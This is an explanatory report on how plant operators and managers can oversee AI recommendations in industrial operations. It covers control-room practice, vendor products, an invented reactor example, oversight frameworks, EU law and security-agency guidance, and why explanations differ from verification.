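# Human oversight of AI recommendations in industrial operations: what people can actually check

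## What an AI recommendation in a plant is and who acts on it

Factories, process plants and utilities have long used automatic equipment for routine control, with people supervising it. Many now also run AI software that learns from plant data and proposes what those people should do next, such as raising a flow, inspecting a pump or scrapping a part. A recommendation is an AI output that proposes an action or judgement affecting production and that a person may accept, change or reject. This choice distinguishes it from ordinary automation, such as a thermostat, which acts without anyone's agreement.

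Engineers call the advisory arrangement "open-loop". Evonik and Imubit (2026), a chemical company and a software firm, use the term for their pilot in Singapore, where operators and engineers on each shift receive a model's findings. In a closed-loop arrangement, the software sends its settings straight to the plant, and people step in only to stop it.

### How a plant runs

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop, which has three parts according to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a manual from the US standards agency. A sensor measures something, such as a temperature. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and works out a correction. An actuator, often a valve or a motor, makes the correction. The cycle repeats every few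 milliseconds in some loops and every few minutes in others.

A chemical plant may have thousands of measurements and control loops. Skogestad (2017), in *Economic Plantwide Control*, sorts them into layers by speed. Regulatory control works in seconds and holds each flow or pressure at its setpoint. Supervisory control works in minutes. Above it are local optimisation (hourly), site-wide optimisation (daily) and scheduling (over weeks). Each layer passes targets to the one below. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes a version in which an optimiser picks the most economical steady operating point, a supervisory controller steers the plant towards it, and the regulatory layer moves the valves within seconds. An AI recommendation enters at one of these layers, and once a person accepts it, the layers below carry it out automatically.

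An operator runs the process from a control room or production line. Operators see the plant through a human-machine interface, the screens that show live values, trends and setpoints and let them change the setpoints. At a refinery or chemical works, these screens usually belong to a distributed control system, a network of local controllers with a supervisory level above them. A database called the data historian stores past measurements. Operators search it for earlier episodes, and engineers train much of their plant AI on it.

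An alarm signals a problem that the operator must act on, usually because a measurement has crossed a set value. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the British safety regulator HSE, says every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) estimates that an operator needs about ten minutes, on average, to assess the situation, act, and see the measurement start to recover. It therefore sets a target of roughly one alarm per operator console every ten minutes. More than ten in ten minutes is an alarm flood. Before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours.

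The plant also has a safety instrumented system, separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state when a fixed limit is crossed. It has its own sensors, logic and valves. NIST explains that engineers often keep it independent so that a failure in normal control cannot disable it, though some newer designs let the two systems communicate. AI advice of the kind described here changes settings in the normal control system. If bad advice pushes a reactor to its limit, the safety system should still shut the reactor down, whoever approved the change. But plenty of bad advice never brings the process near a limit. It can waste steam, spoil product or wear out a pump early, and a working safety system will not prevent that.

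### Who decides, how fast, and when the result is known

Recommendations differ most usefully by the decision they feed. Practice varies between plants, but a typical division looks like this.

| Decision | Who usually decides | Time available | When the result is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control settings | Control room operator, sometimes with a process engineer | Minutes | Minutes to hours, from the plant's own measurements |
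| Fault diagnosis | Operator first, then an engineer or technician | Minutes in an upset, otherwise hours | When someone inspects the equipment |
| Accept or reject a product | Line operator or quality inspector | Seconds per item | At a later test or a customer's complaint; for a good item scrapped by mistake, perhaps never |
| Maintenance | Maintenance planner or reliability engineer | Days to weeks | When a crew opens the machine, or when it fails |
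| Scheduling | Production planner | Hours to weeks | At the end of the planning period, mixed with everything else that happened |

Feedback is quickest for control settings, where an operator who raises a flow can watch the temperature respond. Maintenance decisions are much harder to check. A planner who replaces a bearing early will rarely find out how long the old one would have lasted, so a plant can keep accepting unnecessary replacements for years without anyone noticing. Suppliers are nonetheless promoting AI advice on maintenance. Automation World's *Autonomous Asset Optimization?* (2026) reports that Honeywell, a maker of control systems, wants AI agents to monitor equipment, trace the root causes of problems and recommend repairs.

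Scheduling software tends to compare scenarios. Evonik Oxeno (2025), the Evonik business that makes chemicals from four-carbon hydrocarbons, moved planning for two production sites to a cloud platform that simulates alternative plans. Planners don't have to choose a plan within ten minutes, so their job is very different from the operator's.

The time available is shorter than it looks, because the remedy itself takes time. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, study control rooms for power grids, railways and air traffic, and use a quantity they call the last time to decide:

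last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

On a power grid, the deadline might be when an overloaded line gets so hot that it disconnects automatically. If that is 20 minutes away and the remedy takes 12 minutes to work, the operator has 8 minutes to read the advice, check it and act.

### Three kinds of system behind the advice

Predictive models estimate something that is hard to measure or that nobody has measured yet, such as the temperature in ten minutes, the chance that a bearing fails this month, or whether a photographed part has a crack. To turn the estimate into a recommendation, someone has to add a rule, like "inspect the pump when the chance of failure passes 20%". The rule can be poor even when the estimate is good.

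An optimiser searches for the best settings. Skogestad (2011) states the general problem as minimising a cost while respecting the plant's operating limits. In symbols:

choose *u* to minimise *J*(*u*, *d*), subject to *g*(*u*, *d*) ≤ 0

Here *u* stands for the plant settings that can be adjusted, *d* for conditions that cannot (such as feed composition and weather), *J* for the cost, and *g* for the limits on flows, pressures, temperatures and compositions. Because people write *J* and *g*, an optimiser's perfect solution can still be a bad recommendation if someone wrote down the wrong cost or forgot a limit.

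Many products combine prediction and optimisation. One example is Evonik Oxeno's COMPAS models, which went into live operation at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* describes models that draw on more than a million precalculated simulations and combine AI with physical and chemical equations. Within seconds, they recommend conditions that should use the least energy while keeping the product within specification. Operators review the recommendations before they adjust anything. In one distillation process, daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after operators got a dashboard based on the models in late 2024. That figure doesn't separate savings due to good recommendations from savings due to operators rejecting bad ones.

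Reinforcement learning builds an optimiser by having software try actions, usually in a simulator, and strengthening the ones that score well. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, used it on a distillation tower where operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article sponsored by the project's supplier Yokogawa, describes the steps. The team built a simulator from plant data, trained the model on it, and had engineers examine the model's behaviour. For six months, operators then reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the control system by hand. The model got direct control only after this review period, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and safety systems still active.

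In its first closed-loop test, in early 2022, the model ran the tower for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. It has been in routine use for more than four years, and ENEOS reported that the tower used about 40% less steam in the first year than under manual control. The operators, who judged each setting during the six months, now judge whether to leave the model switched on. *AI in chemical engineering* (2026), a review of the field, still places autonomous operation largely at the research stage, and one tower with two valves is a narrow exception.

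Language-model assistants work with text. They can search procedures and shift logs, summarise an alarm, or draft a list of steps, but they can also produce fluent statements that are false. Plants first used them in offices. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from several governments, still describes them as typically used in business networks, with predictive models nearer the equipment. In 2026, a commercial product brought them into the control room.

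### Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant

Honeywell (2026) launched the Experion Operations Assistant commercially on 19 March, after pilots with partners including the oil companies Chevron and TotalEnergies. It runs on Honeywell's distributed control system, so the advice appears on the console that operators already use. The software captures site-specific knowledge, which language models analyse in real time to warn operators of upcoming problems.

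Honeywell's 2025 brochure *Experion Operations Assistant* describes three views for the operator. The first, a timeline called the lookahead runway, shows scheduled and predicted events for each part of the process. When an alarm sounds, the second shows the relevant measurements and the likely effects upstream and downstream. The third gives step-by-step work instructions taken from the plant's procedures.

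The brochure also describes an approval step before the operator's. An expert or senior operator reviews each piece of analysis and recommended action, and the operator sees only what that person has approved. The expert can consider, with no alarm sounding, whether the response suits the situation it was written for, but only the operator on shift can find out whether the plant is currently in that situation.

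According to Honeywell, the assistant made its predictions in the pilot phase an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm incident would have happened. In an earlier announcement, Honeywell (2025) counted five successful forecasts on one unit at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, with an average warning of 12 minutes. Neither announcement gives the number of false warnings or the number of incidents that came without a warning. Any company would have some difficulty counting false warnings, because if the operator acts on a warning and no incident follows, the warning may have been right, or there may have been nothing to prevent.

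Even if the figure is accurate, a warning of 5 to 10 minutes is modest. The IChemE Safety Centre allows ten minutes for dealing with a single ordinary alarm. The warning gives the operator at most another ten minutes, and the operator must spend some of that time reading and checking the prediction.

Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) describes Honeywell's successor platform, which has one software agent that looks for faulty sensors and another that looks for unusual process behaviour. The platform can take some actions itself, such as replacing the reading of a drifting sensor with a calculated value. A small language model turns written procedures into work instructions in advance, and the plant's experts verify every situation before operators see it. Colin Hams, who manages the product, said this is because AI can be flawed and hallucinate. Chemical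 Processing's *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery* reports that in October 2026 the company announced another platform, for a Nigerian refinery, to help engineers find bottlenecks and evaluate possible adjustments.

### An invented example: the hot reactor

The plant in this example is invented, and so are its numbers.

A chemical reaction gives off heat inside a reactor. Cooling water carries the heat away through a heat exchanger, a set of metal tubes with the hot process fluid on one side and the water on the other. An automatic controller holds the water flow at a setpoint that the operator enters by hand. When the display shows the reactor 4 °C above its target temperature, an AI assistant attributes this to fouling, a layer of deposits on the tubes that slows heat transfer. It recommends raising the cooling water flow from 40 to 46 cubic metres an hour and predicts that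 the temperature will be back on target in 12 minutes. The operator can accept the recommendation, reject it, or enter a different flow.

This short message can be wrong in five ways.

1. **A false input.** The temperature sensor has drifted and reads 4 °C too high, so the reactor was on target all along. If the operator accepts, the displayed temperature falls to the target while the real one falls 4 °C below it. Ordinary alarms may miss this kind of fault, because the false reading stays within the normal range.

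2. **A wrong diagnosis.** The reactor really is hot, but the tubes are clean. A new batch of feed is reacting more strongly and releasing more heat. Extra water may well bring the temperature down anyway, which looks like confirmation. The maintenance crew then opens a clean exchanger, and the feed problem continues.

3. **A wrong predicted effect.** The tubes are fouled, as the assistant said, but the extra water does not cool the reactor enough. Heat removed equals water flow times the water's heat capacity times its rise in temperature. Going from 40 to 46 is 15% more water, and it removes 15% more heat only if each litre still warms up as much as before. It will not, since faster water spends less time in the tubes and the deposits still hold the heat back. A model trained on data from clean tubes would promise too much, and after 12 minutes the reactor might still be 2 °C too hot.

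4. **A breached limit.** Diagnosis and forecast are both correct, but the pump must not deliver more than 45 cubic metres an hour. Perhaps engineers set that limit last week after a repair and nobody entered it in the assistant's software. The recommendation then respects every limit in the software and breaks one in the plant.

5. **A wrong objective.** The advice would work and would break no limit, but it serves the wrong goal. The developers set the assistant to restore the temperature without slowing production. A neighbouring unit draws on the same cooling water, and its product is worth more. The plant would do better to cut the feed to the reactor for a few hours and clean the exchanger overnight.

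One recommendation can contain several of these errors, and waiting to see what happens is a weak way to find them. The displayed temperature may return to target on schedule even if the sensor is faulty, the exchanger is clean, the pump is overloaded or a neighbouring unit is short of water. Recovery on schedule rules out little more than a badly wrong forecast of the displayed temperature.

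## What human oversight means and what the rules ask for

Human oversight means that a person can understand, question, change or stop what an AI system does. The operator does this by accepting or rejecting the advice about the hot reactor. The plant could instead let the assistant adjust the cooling water itself while someone watches, or have an engineer review its decisions at the end of the week. People call all of these human oversight, although they offer very different chances of catching a mistake.

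### Four arrangements

Engineers call it a human in the loop when the operator must approve each action before it happens. If the assistant proposes raising the flow from 40 to 46 cubic metres an hour, the flow stays at 40 until the operator accepts. Waiting for approval causes delay, so a reactor that really is too hot stays hot while the operator deals with another alarm.

Watching with power to stop reverses the default, so a change goes ahead even if nobody looks at the screen. The assistant raises the flow to 46 itself, and the operator can switch back to manual control. How much a late stop can undo depends on the process. Cooling water takes minutes to change the reactor's temperature, so an operator who steps in after three minutes can undo most of the effect. On an inspection line, three minutes of wrongly rejected parts fill a scrap bin that someone has to sort by hand.

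Reviewing decisions afterwards is too late to change them, but it can reveal patterns across many decisions. For example, a process engineer might find that the assistant has diagnosed fouling in eleven hot spells since the spring, and that the maintenance crew found clean tubes in nine of those cases. An operator on one shift could not have known that. The engineer can then have the diagnosis model retrained, or switch it off.

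In the remaining arrangement, engineers set limits in advance and the assistant acts freely inside them. They might allow flows between 36 and 45 cubic metres an hour, only while two temperature sensors agree to within 1 °C. These limits block the change to 46 even when nobody is paying attention, but they can allow a change to 44 that is based on a wrong diagnosis. Someone also has to keep the limits current, and nobody updated them after the pump repair.

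Plants combine these arrangements and move between them, as ENEOS Materials did when it went from operator approval to direct control within fixed limits.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what must be true of a person who can do that reliably. They arrive at four conditions:

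- **Causal power:** the person's actions can change the outcome.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- **Self-control:** the person can make a decision and carry it out, which someone exhausted or bored into inattention may be unable to do.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

They argue that oversight is effective if and only if all four conditions hold. In their view, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome.

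An operator may have to click "approve" before the software changes the cooling water flow, on a screen that shows the recommendation but none of the readings behind it. The operator has causal power if the flow stays at 40 without the click. If the software applies the change after a minute anyway, or a supervisor always reinstates it, the operator has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default.

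The operator mostly lacks epistemic access. They cannot see that the temperature sensor has drifted, cannot tell fouled tubes from a stronger batch of feed, and have no basis for judging the 12-minute forecast. But the screen shows the proposed flow, so an operator who remembers last week's pump repair could reject 46 because it exceeds 45, and one who knows that the neighbouring unit is short of water could object to the goal. The operator can therefore catch some errors, but only if they are visible in the proposed action and the operator remembers the relevant fact.

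Self-control and intentions depend on how the plant organises the job. An operator who is alert for the first few messages of a night shift may click through the fortieth without checking it. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after overriding a system may stop overriding it. If a plant requires a written reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one, its operators have a motive to accept.

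By this account, the operator is not morally responsible for missing the drifted sensor, even though the log records an approval under their name. People in this position also seem to feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an oversight experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash. The experiment doesn't establish that a real choice would have made them better at preventing crashes.

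The four conditions leave designers with much to work out. Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" knowledge but don't say how much is sufficient, because they argue that different jobs need different amounts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) goes into more detail. It describes monitoring as a search for cues, in which overseers gather evidence until they have enough to justify stepping in. For this to work, the cue must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly.

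Suppose the reactor has a second temperature sensor, which reads 4 °C lower than the drifted one. If that reading is in a database the operator cannot open from the console, the cue is unavailable, and the operator needs a new display that shows it. If the reading is on the screen among two hundred other numbers, the operator may not notice the mismatch, so the display needs to highlight it. An operator who does notice the mismatch may conclude that the second sensor is the broken one, and so needs a way to find out which sensor is right.

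Gaube and colleagues add that an overseer can intervene only if they have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and if a suitable action is feasible at that moment. An operator may have the authority to cut the feed to a reactor but still hesitate because doing so would stop a unit downstream.

They also judge effectiveness differently. Sterz and colleagues consider an overseer effective if the four conditions hold, while Gaube and colleagues look at whether oversight makes harm less likely or less severe. Those results matter most to a plant in the end, but serious accidents are rare, and a site could wait years for enough of them to compare. Staff can check the same day whether the operator's screen shows the second sensor. The conditions are therefore more practical to inspect, although meeting them does not prove that accidents will fall.

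The framework includes a template for recording who monitors what, who may intervene and how. The team tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not on a factory or process plant. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the work to the other. Honeywell's Experion assistant divides the work in a similar way. An expert approves advice in advance, and the operator on shift may then assume that someone has already checked it. The trials show that the template helps people notice gaps in written oversight arrangements, but the team did not measure whether anyone then caught more errors.

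### Is the operator an overseer?

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, people correct or stop individual outputs. In the systemic layer, they review performance over many cases and change the model, the task or the organisation. In the compliance layer, they enforce legal and contractual duties. One person can take part in both the task and its oversight, so the operator at the hot reactor counts as both a user of the assistant and a real-time overseer.

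Salgado-Criado (2025) disagrees in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*. Salgado-Criado borrows from control theory to define control as whatever directly steers a process, and oversight as the function that checks whether control is working and can change or remove it. A person who decides in every cycle is part of control. On this view, the operator and the assistant control the reactor together, and the overseer is someone like the production manager, who can withdraw the assistant or change its objective. Salgado-Criado considers it a basic design flaw to put a person in the loop merely to take responsibility for everything the loop does.

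An operator who accepts 98% of recommendations within four seconds may feel careful, and only someone who reviews the whole record will probably notice the pattern. But if operators don't count as overseers, plant managers may feel less obliged to give them the readings they need. The EU's AI Act treats the power to override a single output as part of oversight.

Salgado-Criado interviewed ten executives in Spain between March and May 2023 to learn how managers understand the term. They worked for airlines, hotels, banks and retailers, and used AI for tasks such as pricing, demand forecasting and credit risk. Salgado-Criado also interviewed a nuclear plant engineer and a cybersecurity specialist. The executives disagreed on what oversight meant. Some used the word to mean making decisions, while others meant monitoring or handling exceptions.

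From the interviews, Salgado-Criado drew five considerations that shape how a company designs its oversight:

- how much the decisions matter, singly and in total;
- the goals of the system and of its oversight, including commercial ones;
- the complexity of the system and the model, including how fast things change;
- the skills of the overseers;
- the organisation's culture and its way of assigning accountability.

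Speed directly affects the choice of oversight arrangement. Managers of slow systems could watch dashboards and adjust settings by hand, while fast systems needed automatic alarms and containment. The software's goals could also cause problems, even when it worked as designed. A data science director at a retail chain described an algorithm that maximised profit margins when store managers sometimes needed to clear excess stock, so staff had to change the model directly. The same problem arises at the hot reactor when the assistant's advice protects production at the neighbouring unit's expense. The operator can reject that advice each time, but someone else has to change the objective.

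Oversight also changed as a system aged. Managers examined many individual cases after launch, then moved to aggregate figures once the model seemed reliable. The risk changed too, from under-reliance (rejecting AI advice that is right) to over-reliance (accepting advice that is wrong or that there was good reason to check).

In every application the interviewees described, a person was responsible for oversight, mainly because companies wanted someone to be accountable for the result. This is sensible, but it does not ensure that the person can detect errors. The study covers too few people, nearly all in service industries, to establish how plant managers think. It is better evidence that the word "oversight" in a company's policy may mean different things to the people who carry it out.

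### Assumptions that fail in practice

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists a dozen mistaken assumptions about oversight and, for most of them, describes a case in which things went wrong. The cases come largely from welfare, policing, medicine and transport, but several of the assumptions are just as easy to make in a control room.

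A system that is meant to hand control to a person in unusual situations can do so only if it detects that a situation is unusual. A reading that is 4 °C too high still falls within the reactor's normal range, so it does not trigger a handover from the assistant.

Operators who have a right to override a recommendation may not be able to use it. In Poland, between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. On paper, advisers had causal power because they could change the result. But they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

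The EDPS also argues that a decision is in effect automated if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, though companies may believe otherwise as long as a person makes the final choice. It recommends that organisations treat a system as if it ran autonomously wherever operators rely heavily on its recommendations. For the reactor, this would mean testing the assistant as thoroughly as software that moves the valve directly. That seems right, since requiring approval adds little protection if the operator almost always gives it.

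Oversight also cannot be relied on to make up for a product's weaknesses. The suppliers of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, expected doctors to catch its errors, but many had neither the time nor the understanding of the system to challenge it.

The EDPS also warns against assuming that overseers have good intentions, citing field experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests above fairness. A plant raises different moral questions, but its operators also know what the company rewards. If their monthly bonus depends on output, they may do little to resist advice that keeps production high but wears out a pump.

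The assumption most relevant to industrial work is that people can do the monitoring at all. EDPS quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge concluded that people can only judge whether a computer's decisions look acceptable, because they cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. At the hot reactor, the flow could look acceptable despite any of the five possible errors.

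### What EU law requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law throughout the EU. Its Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the text that Sterz and colleagues quote, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
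- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to use an automated aid's output in place of one's own search for information;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Suppliers must enable these things "as appropriate and proportionate", so the details depend on the case. Article 26 also requires the company that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

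A screen with an "approve" button and no readings would be hard to reconcile with the duty to enable monitoring. But as Sterz and colleagues noticed, the list never mentions the system's inputs. An operator could know the assistant's general limitations, interpret its message correctly and be free to override it, and still not know that the temperature sensor has drifted. A court might decide that monitoring for anomalies requires access to the inputs, but the text does not settle this.

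The stop button also requires planning in a process plant. Switching off an assistant that only gives advice is harmless, but if the assistant controls the cooling water, the reaction will keep giving off heat after the stop. Someone must therefore decide beforehand what water flow the ordinary controller will hold.

All of this applies only to high-risk systems, and an industrial system can count as high-risk in two main ways. The first is under Annex III of the Act, which covers AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, among other critical infrastructure. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, give monitoring water pressure as an example. Annex III does not list chemical works or car factories. The second way is as a safety component of a product that already falls under certain EU safety laws, if those laws require an outside body to assess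 the product.

The decisive term is therefore "safety component", which the EU narrowed in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the regulation, a system has a safety function when its supplier intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, automation or quality control unrelated to safety do not qualify.

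The same law postponed the main duties, partly because the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. The National Law Review reports that the date for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For most AI in regulated products, it moved by a year, to 2 August 2028. The European Commission proposed the law in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

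| AI system in a plant | High-risk? | When the high-risk requirements apply |
|---|---|---|
| Advice meant only to save energy, assist operators or grade product quality | Normally no | They do not |
| Safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Generally yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of pressure equipment or equipment for explosive atmospheres, where an outside body must assess the product | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
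| Safety component of a machine, where an outside body must assess the product | Yes | Through the Machinery Regulation, after a further act due by 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, no plant has to comply with Article 14 yet. The assistant at the hot reactor will probably never have to, because its developers built it for performance optimisation, to restore the temperature without slowing production. A separate safety instrumented system handles dangerous limits. Most of the products in the previous section, such as models that save steam, look similar. The law therefore concentrates on systems that protect people and property, and leaves companies to deal with the commercial losses from bad advice.

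One duty in the Act, Article 4 on AI literacy, does apply to ordinary plant AI, because it applies whatever the level of risk. AI literacy means the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly. Until 2026, companies that supply or use AI had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The European Union then weakened the duty, and they now have to take measures to support its development.

The main text for machines is the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which binds manufacturers and replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives anti-collision devices and cameras that detect people as examples of the AI the Regulation addresses. The Regulation therefore matters more for a robot cell than for advice about cooling water. Under it, a control system that changes its own behaviour through learning must not take a machine beyond its defined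 task and movement space. People must also be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. In the terms used earlier, these requirements combine limits set in advance with a power to intervene.

The Omnibus stopped the AI Act's technical requirements from applying directly to machinery, so that manufacturers would not have to go through two separate assessments. The Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a later act. EUROGIP notes that how well this works will depend on what that act contains, including how it adapts the human oversight requirements to machines.

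### What the security agencies advise

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in six other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology. It is the most specific text for plants, but the agencies state that it is voluntary. A plant can still make parts of it binding on a supplier by contract, which the agencies encourage. They suggest, for example, that buyers demand details of a product's AI features and keep control over switching them off.

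The agencies distinguish AI that gives advice from AI that acts. They propose that plants put AI recommendations through their existing procedure for approving changes. They urge more caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they recommend adding points where a person must intervene, triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the plant's state.

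Suppose the reactor's assistant had permission to adjust the cooling water on its own. It could stop and wait for the operator when the temperature came within 5 °C of a safety limit, when the two temperature sensors disagreed, or when the reactor was starting up. This is a compromise between having the operator approve every change and having the operator only watch. The operator gets fewer requests, and each comes with a reason to look closely. But somebody must choose the triggers in advance, and these would not be set off by a stronger batch of feed if the sensors agreed and the temperature was well below the limit.

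The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can fabricate answers. This doesn't rule out using an assistant to find the right page of a procedure. But the agencies also warn that giving a decision-maker false information can lead to unsafe conditions, damaged equipment or a production halt, so leaving the final decision to a person does not remove the danger. If an operator relies on a language model's answer that a pump can deliver 50 cubic metres an hour, the model has in practice been used to help make the decision.

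The guidance also covers the inputs that Article 14 leaves out. The agencies advise plants to train staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. For the hot reactor, this could be as simple as sending someone to read a gauge on the vessel. The agencies also advise plants to teach staff what to do when an output is wrong, to log the inputs and outputs of AI systems, and to set performance and safety thresholds below which control returns to a system without AI.

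Their advice on explanations is less settled. They encourage operators to ask for clear documentation of how the AI reached its output, so that people can understand and validate it. Later in the same document, they say that tools for explaining AI are designed to help developers understand a model, and that it is "an open question" whether these tools would be adequate for operational technology. A plant that follows the guidance may therefore give its operators explanations without knowing whether the explanations will help them find wrong recommendations.

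## Why an explanation is not the same as a check

An operator who gets AI advice about a hot reactor needs to know whether this particular advice is right. Verification means finding that out using evidence that could show the advice to be wrong, and it takes time, effort and knowledge. An explanation is information about why the AI gave its output, and it may or may not help with verification.

Suppose the assistant also displays how much each input contributed to its diagnosis of fouling: 55% for the reactor temperature, 30% for the weeks since the last cleaning and 15% for the feed rate. That may describe the calculation accurately, but the operator still can't tell from it whether there are deposits on the tubes. If the temperature sensor has drifted, the description can still be accurate even though the calculation used a wrong temperature.

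The cooling water temperatures are better evidence. Suppose the water normally warms by 10 °C in the heat exchanger. If it now warms by 12 °C at the same flow, the reaction is giving off about 20% more heat than usual, which fouling does not explain. The operator can read both water temperatures in under a minute, and the readings could show that the assistant is wrong. They can't prove it right, though, because a normal rise of 10 °C would fit a drifted sensor as well as fouled tubes.

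### Fok and Weld's argument

Much research on explainable AI has produced information like those percentages. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, set out to explain why it so often failed to improve people's decisions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person adds something to the AI only by accepting its right advice and rejecting its wrong advice. Someone who accepts everything is exactly as accurate as the AI, and someone who ignores it is as accurate as before.
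2. To do this, the person must tell right advice from wrong in the case at hand. Knowing that the AI is right nine times in ten does not reveal which case is the tenth.
3. Knowing how a model weighed its inputs does not show that its output is true.
4. So an explanation helps with a single decision only as far as it lowers the cost of verifying the advice.

People who design explanations would dispute the third step. Fok and Weld support it with two explanations that look alike because both highlight text. In one, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. The reader can see that the answer is right. In the other, an AI judges a film review to be favourable and highlights its praise for the special effects. The review does praise the effects, but it ends by calling the film terrible. To discover this, the reader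 has to read the whole review, which was the original task.

On this account, it matters little for a single decision whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An AI could guess Einstein's birthplace and afterwards look up a sentence that states it. If the AI gave that sentence as its explanation, the explanation would be unfaithful, but the reader could still use it to check the answer.

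"Verifiable" has another meaning in this field. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) calls for explanations that people can verify, but the claims they verify are about the model, for instance that one part of it produces a U-shaped curve of risk against age. An engineer could likewise prove that the reactor assistant's estimate of fouling rises with the weeks since the last cleaning, but even a flawless proof would not show whether the tubes are fouled.

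Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions. They accept that information about how a model works can help developers find faults and auditors check compliance. Unlike the operator on shift, a process engineer who reviews the assistant's record could use the 55% figure as a reason to install a second sensor, because the diagnosis relies so heavily on one.

### Hard to solve, easy to check

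Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. To find out whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, a person may have to explore dozens of dead ends. If the AI answers yes and draws a path, the person only has to follow the line and check that it crosses no walls. The work then depends on the length of the path rather than the number of dead ends.

They compare this with NP-complete problems, which have no known fast general method of solution, although anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. An example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. The number of possible colourings grows exponentially with the number of points, but a checker only has to look at each link once in a finished colouring. Computer scientists call the finished colouring a certificate, and the drawn path plays the same role in the maze. The comparison is loose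 because a computer solves an ordinary maze quickly, though a person can follow a drawn path much faster than they can find one.

The maze check can only confirm that a path exists. If the drawn path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the AI's "yes" is right. If it crosses a wall, another path may exist, so the "yes" may still be right. If the AI answers "no", it has no path to draw, and the person has to go back to searching the maze. The check on the cooling water, by contrast, can only refute the diagnosis of fouling. An operator needs to know whether a check can confirm an answer or only refute it, or they will think a passed check proves more than it does.

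When checking is cheap and reliable, even a poor adviser is useful. Suppose a person accepts the AI's answer whenever it is right and otherwise solves the problem alone. Then:

team accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

Here *p* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the person's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right 10% of the time. Its explanations always let the person tell whether it is right. With its help, a person who is 80% accurate alone would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and a person who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55%.

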